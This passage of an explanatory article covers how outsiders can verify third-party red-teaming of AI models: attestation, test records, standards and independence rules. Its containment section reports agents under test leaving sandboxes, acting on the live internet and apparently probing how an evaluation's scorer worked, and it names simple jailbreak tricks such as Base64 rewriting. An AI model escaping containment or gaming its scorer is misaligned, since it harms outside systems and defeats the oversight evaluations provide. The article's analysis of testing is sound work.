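# Verifying third-party adversarial testing of AI systems without conducting it

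## What is the difference between testing an AI system and attesting that it was tested?

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means trying to make an AI system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. The name comes from military war games, where American "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams," and it reached AI through cybersecurity, where a red team imitates an attacker targeting a particular network. To red-team a chat model, testers get a list of things the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing tactics, to see whether it will do them anyway. That description comes from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, which held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. The participants, from universities, government and companies, acknowledged that the field had no best practices yet.

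Definitions of red teaming also vary. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Spring and Bawa reserve the term for evaluation by third parties, which would exclude developers' in-house red teams. A wider definition that includes them is more useful here, because outsiders want to find out, among other things, who employs the tester.

Most people who rely on an adversarial test of an AI system never see the test. A hospital buying a chat model, or an insurer pricing the risk of its failures, reads in the developer's documentation that an outside firm attacked the model and succeeded some small percentage of the time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that developers often omit the method from these accounts and sometimes don't name the outside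 evaluators. Readers can't redo the work themselves. They can hope that someone checks whether the testers did the work as described, which is a different job from testing.

### One test, 2,000 attempts

In a hypothetical case, an outside firm tries 2,000 times to make one version of a chat model fail and scores 40 of those attempts as successes. The attack success rate, or the share of attempts scored as successes, is 2%.

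To get that number, the firm first needs access to the model, and it probably won't get much. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators have only "black-box" access, which means they can send prompts and read replies but can't see inside the model. The firm also needs a set of harmful requests and a rule for what counts as a failure. It has to fix the settings, including the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message) and the temperature, which controls how random the replies are.

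Next, the firm runs the attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) lists some simple ones, such as adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" or rewriting the request in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Finally, the firm has to score 2,000 replies. It can use people, a crude keyword search, or a second language model as judge.

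A verifier does almost none of this. It asks for the test record, which covers the system version, tester, protocol, attempts, outputs, scores and times. It might compare the times with the developer's access logs, count the entries, read some of the 40 successes and some of the 1,960 failures to check whether they were scored correctly, and find out who owns the firm and who paid it. It may repeat a small part of the test, but it ends with a judgment about the firm's claims rather than a new finding about the model. Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction, defining evaluation as measuring or characterizing a system and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true.

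### The parties

The developer builds the system and the tester attacks it. The verifier checks claims about a test it did not carry out. The relying party acts on the outcome. For example, a customer signs a contract, an insurer sets a premium, or a regulator approves a product.

The log operator, a less familiar role, keeps an append-only register where testers and others file signed statements, and returns a receipt for each one. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues liken this to notarization in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (RFC 9943), an internet standard. A dishonest tester can still register a false statement but will have trouble disowning it later.

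One organization can hold two of these roles. For instance, a regulator may do its own verifying. But if the tester verifies its own test, the relying party has to take the tester's word for the result.

People who work on product standards classify organizations by their stake in the sale. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the supplier the first party, the purchaser or user the second, and an independent body the third. So a developer's in-house red team does first-party testing, and a bank that attacks a model before buying it does second-party testing. Under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) definition, the firm in the example is a third party if it has no interest in the supplier and no interest as a user of the product being tested.

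Third parties are paid for their assessments, so their independence is narrower than it sounds. Merkel (2021) notes in the NIST slides *Self Declaration and Attestation* that third parties have a financial interest in the assessment itself. Brundage and colleagues note that AI evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and they cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

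### From a result to an attestation

Standards bodies use the term conformity assessment for demonstrating that a product, process, system, person or body fulfills specified requirements. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, describe a sequence that leads from a requirement to a statement outsiders can rely on. Someone sets the requirement, someone determines the facts by testing, inspection or audit, and someone decides from that evidence whether the object has been shown to meet the requirement. Only then does someone issue a statement that it has, which is the attestation. Testing, they write, "does not include an attestation," though it can be the basis for one. Merkel associates determination with the question "How do we know it performs?" and attestation with the question of who says so.

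In the running example, the 2,000 attempts are the determination. The 2% rate can't be judged a pass or a fail until somebody sets a requirement. If a buyer's contract requires a rate below 3% under a named protocol, a reviewer can compare the result with that requirement, decide whether it is met, and attest to the decision.

A verifier might also attest that the test itself met its requirements, and outsiders need this attestation first. The object of the assessment is then the testing process rather than the model. The two assessments can easily reach different conclusions. A verifier could truthfully attest that a test was run impeccably even if the model failed 60% of the time. It could also examine a test with a flattering result and find that the test did not meet its requirements. NIST's glossary entry *Conformity Assessment* explicitly allows for a finding that requirements were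 not met.

An attestation's name depends on who makes it. A supplier issues a declaration of conformity, and a third party issues a certification. Accreditation is third-party attestation about the assessors, for example that a laboratory is competent to run a certain kind of test. Merkel calls declarations by far the most common practice for products worldwide, and a public one at least gives other people something to challenge. Carnahan and Phelps think declarations suit cases where the consequences of failure are minor, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. A chat model with millions of users may not be such a case. Even certification has limited legal standing. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary page that reproduces the international definition, includes a note that the assurance does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees.

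"Attestation" has a second meaning, and both appear in writing about AI. Birkholz and colleagues describe the two. In one NIST publication, attestation is a process in which a machine signs measurements held securely in its hardware and the party requesting them validates the signature and the measurements. In ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary that Carnahan and Phelps use, it means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that somebody has demonstrated fulfillment of specified requirements. The hardware process involves no judgment about quality, so a server could return a valid report on a model that nobody had tested. A certifier could also attest to a test run on machines with no special hardware. Birkholz and colleagues advise writers to qualify the word. From here on, "attestation" alone has the ISO/IEC meaning, and "remote attestation" means the hardware process, which can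 help tie a result to a particular model.

### Why not just run the test again?

Repeating the test would be the most convincing check, but it is usually difficult. The system may be confidential, or the developer may have given the tester access that it won't give to anyone else. Brundage and colleagues expect repeating tests to get harder, partly because developers may deploy some dangerous systems only internally.

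The test material can also be hazardous. A working set of attacks on a model's safeguards is useful to the people the safeguards are meant to stop, and developers already withhold details of how they think someone might misuse a model to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. CSET wants more openness but accepts that companies have understandable proprietary and security reasons for keeping their test methods private.

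Few people are good at adversarial testing, and if every hospital and insurer had to test every model itself, only the technically sophisticated ones could do it. At a 2024 workshop summarized in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the testing nonprofit Humane Intelligence, called for a pipeline to train evaluators. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said there was no clear framework for deciding which evaluators to trust, and in what areas.

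An outsider who neither repeats the tests nor verifies them has to believe the developer. Chowdhury complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves." Hiring an outside tester only partly solves this problem. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information, usually under contracts the public never sees. An outsider therefore has reason to check both the third party's report and the developer's account of it.

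### Hashes and signatures

Such checks rely heavily on two cryptographic tools. One is the hash, a fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a file of any length. The same file always produces the same string, but changing one score in the test record from "failed" to "succeeded" will almost certainly produce a different one. NIST, which publishes the standard formulas, calls them secure because nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to a matching file, or find two files that share a hash. The firm can therefore publish the hash of its test record on the day it finishes, without showing anyone the hazardous contents. When a verifier receives the record three months later, it recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. A match means that this is the file the firm had on that day. It doesn't mean that the contents are true, because the firm could have hashed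 a made-up record.

A digital signature ties a record to its signer. The firm holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. It uses the secret key to sign the record, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the record. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a successful check gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to an outsider as evidence of who signed, so the firm can't easily deny it later. These assurances depend on the firm keeping its secret key secret and on the verifier knowing whose public key it is using. Like a hash, a valid signature doesn't show that the record is true.

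### The six claims

The statement "An independent firm tested our model and found a 2% attack success rate" contains at least six claims. Each needs different evidence and can be true even if the next is false.

1. **The test took place when stated.** The evidence has to carry a date that the firm could not have made up afterwards, such as entries in the developer's access logs or a hash that a log operator registered at the time. Suppose it all checks out, and the firm did send 2,000 prompts in the first week of March. The developer may still have connected the firm to a more cautious version of the model than the one customers use.

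2. **The tester ran it on the stated system.** Here the verifier needs an exact identifier for the model, perhaps a hash of its files, and a note of the settings, because the same model can behave quite differently under another system prompt or temperature. With black-box access the firm itself may not know what was answering. And if the system was the right one, the people attacking it may have been beginners, or a subsidiary of the developer under another name.

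3. **The tester was independent and competent.** Ownership records, the contract, the source of the money, earlier work and any accreditation all bear on this. Competence affects the number directly, since the success of red-teaming depends on skill: a rate of 2% may reflect a sturdy model or a clumsy attacker. A good firm can also cut corners. Say the protocol called for testers to adapt each attack after a refusal, and the firm, short of time, ran a fixed list of prompts and stopped at 2,000.

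4. **The tester followed the stated protocol.** To check this the verifier needs the protocol as it stood before the test, and a record detailed enough to compare with it. The counting rule is easy to overlook. Suppose the 2,000 attempts were 200 harmful requests tried ten times each. If the 40 successes fell on 40 different requests, the firm could report that it broke 2% of attempts or 20% of requests, and both would be correct. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 89% and 31%, in which the first method had 392 replies per request to find a success and the second had one. A request that works once in 100 tries will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Even with the right rule, a firm that followed the protocol to the letter may have left some attempts out of the report, or scored them badly.

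5. **The results are complete and correctly scored.** Omission can change the picture a great deal: if the firm dropped another 500 attempts, of which 160 got through, the real rate was 8%. Scoring errors are subtler. In the simplest case, Chouldechova and colleagues show, the rate one should expect to read is *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the true rate, *t* is the share of real failures that the judge catches and *f* is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In their illustration two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet one system reads as 60% and the other as 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. Low rates are especially exposed. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 50 would be expected to report 40 successes in 2,000 attempts against a model that never failed once. So the verifier wants the replies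 themselves, along with some measure of how often the judge errs on this particular system. Suppose it gets them and the 2% stands. The developer may still be drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

6. **The results support the safety conclusion.** This takes an argument, and no record can supply it alone. Chouldechova and colleagues separate descriptive claims, about what happened in these attempts, from evaluative ones, such as that one system is safer than another. The second kind depends on whether the requests stood for the danger in question. In one published set of "harmful" prompts they found a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which breaks no reasonable reading of the usage policies it was supposed to violate. Of ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, they judged one to be a clear violation. A model that answers such prompts will look dangerous,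 and a model that refuses them may only be prudish.

The first five claims are about the past, and a verifier with good enough records can mostly settle them. The sixth is the one that most often goes beyond what a sound test supports, partly because of the testing method itself.

### What red-teaming can't show

According to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. If the scoring is right, each of the 40 successes shows a way to make the model fail. The other 1,960 attempts show only that those specific attempts did not work on that day under those settings.

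More attempts provide only limited assurance. If all 2,000 had failed, and if they had been drawn at random from some population of attacks, the usual statistical bound would put that population's success rate below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence. That would still allow up to about 1,500 successes in a million further attempts of the same kind. Real attackers also search for attacks nobody has tried, rather than drawing at random, and they share the ones that work.

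An attestation has the same limit. It can give a relying party good reason to believe the test record, which puts that party in roughly the same position as the people who ran the test. It can't put the party in a better position, because the verifier learns nothing about the model that the testers didn't already know. If the testers missed a weakness, the record won't include it, and even a perfect attestation won't reveal it.

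CSET observes that people often take a promise to red-team a model for safety as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. Similarly, the public has long thought that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, though auditors' actual mandate is more modest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed a developer that had cited "advanced security red teaming" in support of its measures against the theft of its models. The assessors gave the developer 10% for proof that the measures were sufficient, because red-teaming gathers evidence and a developer still has to argue that the evidence is enough.

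Test results can also go out of date. Developers often change models, filters and system prompts, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An attestation that a firm tested a particular version in March remains true, but a buyer in June needs to know whether that version is still in use.

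## What do standards require of an independent red-teamer?

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document on AI safety. One of its commitments was to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator." To attest that a company has kept this promise, a verifier first has to decide what "independent" means, including whether the evaluator can also sell software to the developer or have a founder who used to work there. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators have no uniform set of rules, and they face potential conflicts of interest and an imbalance of power with the companies they assess.

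A verifier can't attest that the firm met the requirements until somebody has written them down. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a blog post by an audit firm, describes how auditors work under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside traditional financial audits. One party is responsible for the thing under examination. That party, or a separate expert, measures it against stated criteria, and a practitioner then gives assurance about the result. Without criteria, the practitioner can offer only an opinion. BABL AI thinks this structure already fits AI but lacks the right content.

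The wording of a requirement affects whether a verifier can check it. A standard that says "The tester shall be competent" doesn't specify any evidence to look up. If it instead says "The test record shall name everyone who wrote attacks and list their earlier engagements", the verifier can compare that record with the firm's contracts and staff lists. A requirement can still be useless even if it is easy to check, such as a rule that every report must be 50 pages long.

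### Which requirements exist, and who enforces them?

The most formal scheme is the Security Testing of AI accreditation, launched on 25 August 2026 by CREST, a not-for-profit body that accredits cybersecurity companies. CREST assesses a provider's technical expertise, practitioners' competence, testing methods, governance, quality controls, tools, processes for identifying AI-specific risks, and the evidence supporting its conclusions (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Applicants must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into computer systems) or apply for it at the same time. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, non-members can also apply.

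CREST accredits the provider and does not certify individual tests, so an accredited firm can still do poor work on a particular test or assign it to trainees. If the firm in the running example were accredited, a buyer would know that CREST had examined its staff and methods, but would still know nothing about the 2,000 attempts in March, including whether the firm made them.

The names of CREST's AI accreditations are also easy to confuse. On 28 July, Simpson (2026) announced a CREST accreditation for firms that use AI in their own security work and wrote that one for firms that test AI systems would follow. A firm could meet the July requirements without having tested a chat model, and Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* describes them as an optional module.

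OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, released *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* in February 2026. It lists green flags and red flags for people choosing a red-teaming firm or an automated tool. The criteria are guidance, and the buyer checks vendors against them.

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators, published AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, founded and chairs the forum, and describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist. In September 2026, the forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter to developers about evaluators who work inside AI companies. Neither document is legally binding.

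ETSI, a European standards body, sets requirements for companies that build AI systems (developers) and companies that run them (operators). Its cybersecurity standard EN 304 223 requires developers to security-test a system before releasing it and operators to test it before deploying it. The standard recommends, but does not require, independent testers with relevant skills. It also recommends that developers share their findings with operators, which falls short of publishing them. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

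Standards for red-teaming as a technique have come more slowly. ISO/IEC 42119-7, the red-teaming part of an international series on AI testing by ISO and IEC, was still a draft in 2025. That year, NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing Evaluation Verification and Validation* proposed a more general text. NIST writes a "zero draft" and then hands it over to the international standards process, where NIST expects no more influence than any other contributor. NIST planned to leave out specific recommendations on methods because they were changing too fast.

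The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) also gives guidance to third-party evaluators, on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. One member, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), hopes that agreement among the institutes will make evaluations easier to compare.

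| Document | Binding? | Who checks conformity? | Test, record or publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST Security Testing of AI | No; firms apply for it | CREST, for the firm as a whole | Record: evidence behind the firm's conclusions |
| OWASP vendor criteria | No | The buyer | Test: whether the vendor can do a meaningful one |
| AEF-1 | No | Whoever applies the checklist | Conditions for the test, with some disclosure of interests |
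| AI Evaluator Forum letter | No | Nobody | Test, and openness about methods, findings and access |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Only through a law or contract | Depends on the law or contract | Test, with findings shared with operators |
| NIST outline | No; a proposal | Nobody | Test: a framework for designing one |

The entries in the "Binding?" column can change with the law. The European Commission has already held a workshop on who should count as a qualified external evaluator, which it reports in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

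### Independence

Rules about money are the easiest to write. In its September letter, the forum asks that AI companies not own, govern, or do other significant business with the organizations that evaluate them. It also asks evaluators to refuse any payment or reward that depends on their findings. Wondrasek (2026), in *The Evaluation Trust Paradox*, a post for a software company, attributes a similar list to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models: no pay that depends on results, no organizational or financial control by the provider, and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

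A verifier can check most of this from paperwork. In the running example, a fixed fee of $200,000 would pass. A $150,000 fee plus a $50,000 bonus if the attack success rate was under 3% would fail, even if the firm never let the bonus affect its work.

A fixed fee doesn't stop a firm from hoping to be hired again, and money is only one of the ties between evaluators and developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) illustrates this with a story about a brother and sister who found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organization funded by their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to match what he gave up. He also worries that he won't be invited to do more evaluations if his report is harsh.

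Bak-Coleman uses the story to criticize AEF-1. He argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor, but the standard does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. He also finds the standard too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and objects that an evaluator's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

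Better drafting could close several of these gaps. For instance, a standard could bar anyone who has worked for the developer in the past two years or is negotiating a job there, and could extend the rule to close relatives. But a strict rule might leave very few eligible testers, since many of the people who know how to attack a frontier model learned it at a company that builds one.

The worry about future access is harder to address, because the developer decides who gets access next time, whatever the tester promises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as a property of the arrangements around an evaluation (who controls the compute, data, funding and model access) rather than of evaluators alone. For joint testing programs, it proposes written, multi-year access with stated renewal terms. This would also help with Bak-Coleman's problem, because a firm whose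 access already runs to 2029 has less to fear from reporting a bad result in 2026.

Another approach is to have someone other than the developer pay the evaluator. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses separating who pays from who evaluates, using a fund that someone has to divide among qualified organizations. The developer could no longer directly reward a friendly evaluator with more work, but whoever ran the fund could, so a verifier would want to know who that was.

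*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds rotation, which can reduce familiarity bias and the risk that evaluators adopt the developer's perspective over repeated engagements. Rotating firms conflicts with long-term access, because each new firm has to learn the system from scratch. Keeping the firm and rotating its staff seems like a reasonable compromise, though the firm itself still has a stake in its relationship with the developer.

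### Competence

A tester's skill matters most when a test finds nothing. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a particular serious weakness. If a tester who would find it 90% of the time reports nothing, the buyer should lower that estimate to about 9%. If the tester would find it only 20% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 44%. A buyer who doesn't know how skilled the tester is can't tell how far to lower the estimate.

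Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* describes a market ranging from consulting engagements to automated platforms, in which many buyers can't tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or just runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get a model past its restrictions). The OWASP criteria are meant to expose the "jailbreak-only" vendors. They cover simple systems such as chatbots, as well as agents that call software tools and workflows in which several agents work together. Testing these agents and workflows takes quite different skills from testing a chatbot.

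CREST's approach has the advantage that someone other than the buyer vets the tester. Its penetration-testing prerequisite also makes sense for a system connected to a company's databases and email, where manipulating the model may be only the first step of an attack. The prerequisite suits other kinds of red-teaming less well. Biologists who can tell dangerous answers about pathogens from harmless ones would be valuable testers of a chat model, but most have no penetration-testing experience. An accredited security firm, meanwhile, may be excellent at stealing data through a chatbot but unable to judge whether its answers about chemistry are correct.

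A competence requirement therefore has to specify the danger being tested for. In its letter, the forum partly does this by asking developers to use several evaluation organizations across priority risk areas, each with deep expertise in its own area. A verifier could also ask for a detection rate, measured by planting known weaknesses in a practice system and counting how many the tester finds. This would give a better estimate of figures like the 90% and 20% above than a résumé does, but it would only measure performance on weaknesses somebody had thought to plant.

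### Access, and the system to test

CREST's standard applies to the whole system. Tarre's list includes the application around the model, the prompts and system instructions, data sources, memory, plugins and other tools, and downstream systems that the model's outputs affect. It also includes retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to read, and the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates these parts. In the running example, the firm sent prompts to a chat model and read the replies. If a hospital connected that model to patient records, it could learn little from the 2% rate about whether a malicious document could make the model reveal someone's file.

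The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* recommends that evaluators work out what a system can do, which guardrails it has and what happens if they fail, then test it in an environment set up like the real one. Evaluators should reach the system the way its users do, for example through the same programming interface.

This realism makes results more variable. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluations, told NPR that each step outward, from a model to a system to several interacting agents, adds sources of variance that affect the final result. A retrieval index that changed overnight could alter the attack success rate even if the model stayed the same. For a verifier, this means the record has to describe much more than the model version, and two honest tests of "the same" system may produce different results.

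User-level access also isn't always enough. A tester who wants to know whether the model or a separate filter blocked an attack may need the filter's logs, which the developer must agree to share. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that a contract between developer and evaluator cover access rights, security and information handling, independence, and legal protection for the evaluator. It may be hard to foresee every kind of access the evaluator will need, so a contract that grants only the access it lists could stop the work partway through.

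Formal access can also be limited. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* applies its questions to Kenya's part in a joint exercise on testing AI agents. Kenya's access came through the exercise, and the public record does not give its duration or the terms for renewing it. A country or firm in that position can truthfully report that it took part in a test, even if it could not go back a month later to follow up on something odd. The requirement should cover whether the tester can return.

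### Method

Most of the documents leave the choice of attacks to the tester and regulate the steps around it. For example, the *CHECK Scheme Standard*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sets the terms on which companies can join CHECK, a scheme for ordinary penetration testing. It has separate parts for the company, the technical testing methodology and report writing, so a company can pass on its staffing and organization and still fail on how it tests or reports its findings.

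For AI, a method requirement would at least make the tester write down a threat model, which describes who might attack the system, what they want and what they can do. It would also fix the counting rule, the scoring rule and the point at which the tester stops. The firm in the running example could commit to 200 harmful requests and ten tries at each, with two people reading every reply that the automatic judge flags, and still choose the wording of its prompts.

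How much freedom the tester should have depends on why the developer hired it. In *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says an outside assessment can confirm a developer's own claims, add an independent method, or supply expertise the developer lacks. A firm hired to confirm a result should stay close to the original protocol, because otherwise a different result could reflect a change in the test. A firm hired for its expertise needs room to depart from the protocol, since the developer may not know what to ask for.

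A related requirement concerns who chooses the dangers to test for. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* asks who defines the harms, tasks and metrics and who decides how results are scored. If the developer supplies all 200 requests, the developer has decided what counts as dangerous, even if an outside firm runs them flawlessly. The record should show who wrote the requests, whichever party the contract assigns that task.

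### Containment

An agent can affect bystanders during a test far more than a chat model that only answers prompts, because it takes actions through software tools. Several agents did so in 2026. Wondrasek reports that in July UK AISI caught agents in its own cyber evaluations taking 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to hold them, and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had accessed real systems at three organizations. The Anadolu Agency, reporting Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July, described the evaluations as misconfigured.

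UK AISI is an outside tester, so its case shows why containment can't be the developer's job alone. Testers measuring a model's capabilities often ask for its safety filters to be turned off, and UK AISI's tests also gave the agents open internet access. Once the filters are off, any remaining barrier between the model and the outside world is one the tester built. UK AISI later wrote that its own design choices and configurations had enabled the behavior, and announced that it intended to work with METR on an independent review of its conduct.

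The tester should list the systems an agent may touch and block the rest, have someone watching who can stop a run, and tell anyone affected if an agent gets outside the permitted systems. It should also log everything the agent does. The same duties should cover the tester's own attack tools, which increasingly use AI. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports CREST's finding that 81% of firms offering threat-led penetration testing, which imitates particular real-world attackers, use AI beyond experimentation, although with limited autonomy.

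Spot checks would probably miss incidents as rare as the ones Anthropic reported. If each of the three took up one run, a reviewer who drew 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Monitoring therefore has to cover every run, preferably while it is happening.

Poor containment can also make the test's scores unreliable. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident and reported in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. A score is much weaker evidence if the system under test could have studied the scorer, so a verifier who sees a containment failure in the log should check the scores as well as the damage.

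Containment conflicts with realism. Singapore AISI wants a test environment that reflects production, where many agents have internet access. A tester can build a simulated internet, but the simulation leaves things out, and the agent may behave differently in it. A standard can't remove this conflict, but it can require the tester to record which compromise it chose. If the tester then reports that the agent did not attack outside systems, readers can tell whether it had the opportunity.

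### Reporting

A standard can require that a test take place, that the tester keep a record of it, or that somebody publish the results, and these requirements help different people. A hospital might be satisfied with a contract that requires a test, but a verifier needs the record, and the public can see the results only if somebody publishes them.

CREST's scheme mainly concerns the record of the testing. Tarre says it scrutinizes how providers reach their findings as much as the findings themselves. The forum's letter goes further on publication. It calls for embedded evaluators to disclose how they tested, what they found, how much access they had and what terms they worked under, and for developers to help actively. It also calls for evaluators to be free to share where they disagree with each other or with company employees.

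*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* accepts that developers may need confidentiality agreements, limits on copies kept off-site, and rules on how evaluators store their notes, delete them or leave them with a third party (escrow). It also warns that too much developer control over the notes can undermine the assessment's independence, or at least its credibility. If the developer can delete the notes, a later verifier may find only the final report. Escrow seems better because the notes survive and neither side can quietly edit them.

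Reports should also state which safeguards were on, which takes only a line. Wondrasek warns that unreported changes to the guardrails make a result look safer than it is. If the firm in the running example got its 2% with the filters on, the figure would understate what the model does without them. But if the filters were off, the figure may overstate the risk to customers who use the filtered version.

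### Does a standard turn red-teaming into a checklist?

Many people who do adversarial testing object to standardizing it, with good reason. Attackers change their methods, so a fixed list of attacks goes out of date, and developers can train their models to refuse everything on it. CSET's *AI Red Teaming Design* gives the example of a bank that hires a red team. Lockpicks help the team test the building's security, but they may get in the way if the team is trying to talk its way past the staff. If the tools don't match the bank's priorities, the test may give the bank a false sense of security. A standard that required lockpicks in every bank's test would repeat that mistake across the industry.

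The worry is more serious because prescribing specific attacks now would lock in methods that experts don't trust. Reuel told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, said it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test.

The usual reply is that a standard can specify the process and leave the choice of attacks to the testers. Simpson describes CREST's requirements for testing AI as technology-agnostic, and NIST left specific methods out of its planned draft for much the same reason. Requirements to name the testers, write down the threat model, log every attempt and contain the agents would apply equally well to an attack that nobody has invented yet.

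This reply mostly works, but it makes results somewhat harder to compare. UK AISI wants comparable evaluations, and two teams inventing their own attacks will produce rates that differ for reasons unrelated to the models. One solution is to split the test. Suppose the firm in the running example uses 500 of its 2,000 attempts on a fixed set of attacks and the other 1,500 on attacks it chooses, and gets 5 successes from the fixed set (1%) and 35 from the rest (about 2.3%). If the developer then trains the next version to refuse the fixed set, the rates might become 0% and 2.3%. Readers who see both rates will notice that the model improved only against the attacks the developer knew about. A single combined rate would fall from 2% to 1.75%, which would look like modest overall progress.

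A process standard also can't ensure that testers try hard. A tester making little effort can name its staff, write a threat model, log 2,000 minor variations on one attack and still comply fully. Competence therefore needs its own requirement, and a verifier should read some of the attempts rather than only count them.

The objection seems stronger against rules on independence. A standard doesn't need to prescribe attacks, but it has to specify which jobs, shares and relatives disqualify a tester, and people can arrange their affairs around those rules. The brother in Bak-Coleman's story no longer works for the company or owns any of it, so he could truthfully answer questions about both while his sister's job offer sat in his inbox.

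## How can a verifier check a test it did not run?

Suppose a verifier has looked into who owns the testing firm and who paid it, and now has the record of the March test. The verifier could spend an hour reading the firm's report or several weeks repeating the attacks.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, an outsider examines how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, the outsider tests the model with its own methods, which can include adversarial testing. The verifier's job is confirmatory, although it is checking the robustness assessment of another outsider, the firm that made the 2,000 attempts, rather than the developer's own tests.

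The table lists the main checks, roughly from weakest to strongest. The numbers refer to the six claims.

| Check | What the verifier needs | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | The report | Safety conclusion (6), in part |
| Reviewing the method | Protocol, requests, scoring rule | Safety conclusion (6) |
| Interviewing testers | Time with the staff | Competence (3) and protocol (4), in part |
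| Re-scoring a sample | Full transcripts | Scoring (5), and protocol (4) in part |
| Watching part of the test | An arrangement made beforehand | Date (1), tester (3) and protocol (4), for the sessions watched |
| Re-performing part of it | The same model and settings | System (2) and results (5), in part |
| Planting faults | Altered systems and the testers' time | Competence (3) |

A verifier carries out more or fewer of these checks depending on the level of assurance it has agreed to give. None of them reliably reveals unreported test runs.

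### Reading, reviewing and asking

Even a reader with only the report can catch some mistakes. If the firm made 2,000 attempts and reports a success rate of 2.13%, the report contains an error, because no whole number of successes out of 2,000 gives that rate. The Forum describes a more thorough reading, which it calls holistic review, in which reviewers follow the argument from the test results to the safety claim and look for faulty steps, such as treating a failure to find weaknesses as proof that there are none. The Forum concedes that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from the system that is running.

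In a methodology review, the verifier asks whether the test measures the danger it is supposed to. The Forum's example is a "capture the flag" hacking exercise, which may test real offensive ability or just skill at puzzles. For the chat model, a reviewer would read the 200 harmful requests and ask whether a real attacker would want the answers. This review can expose a badly designed test, but it can't catch mistakes the testers made while running it.

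A verifier can interview the testers. For example, it can ask two of them separately why they gave up on one line of attack, then compare their answers with the transcripts. People who wrote the attacks should be able to explain them. But testers forget things, and some will want to protect their employer, so interviews seem more useful for deciding what to check than as evidence on their own.

### A methodology review: gpt-oss

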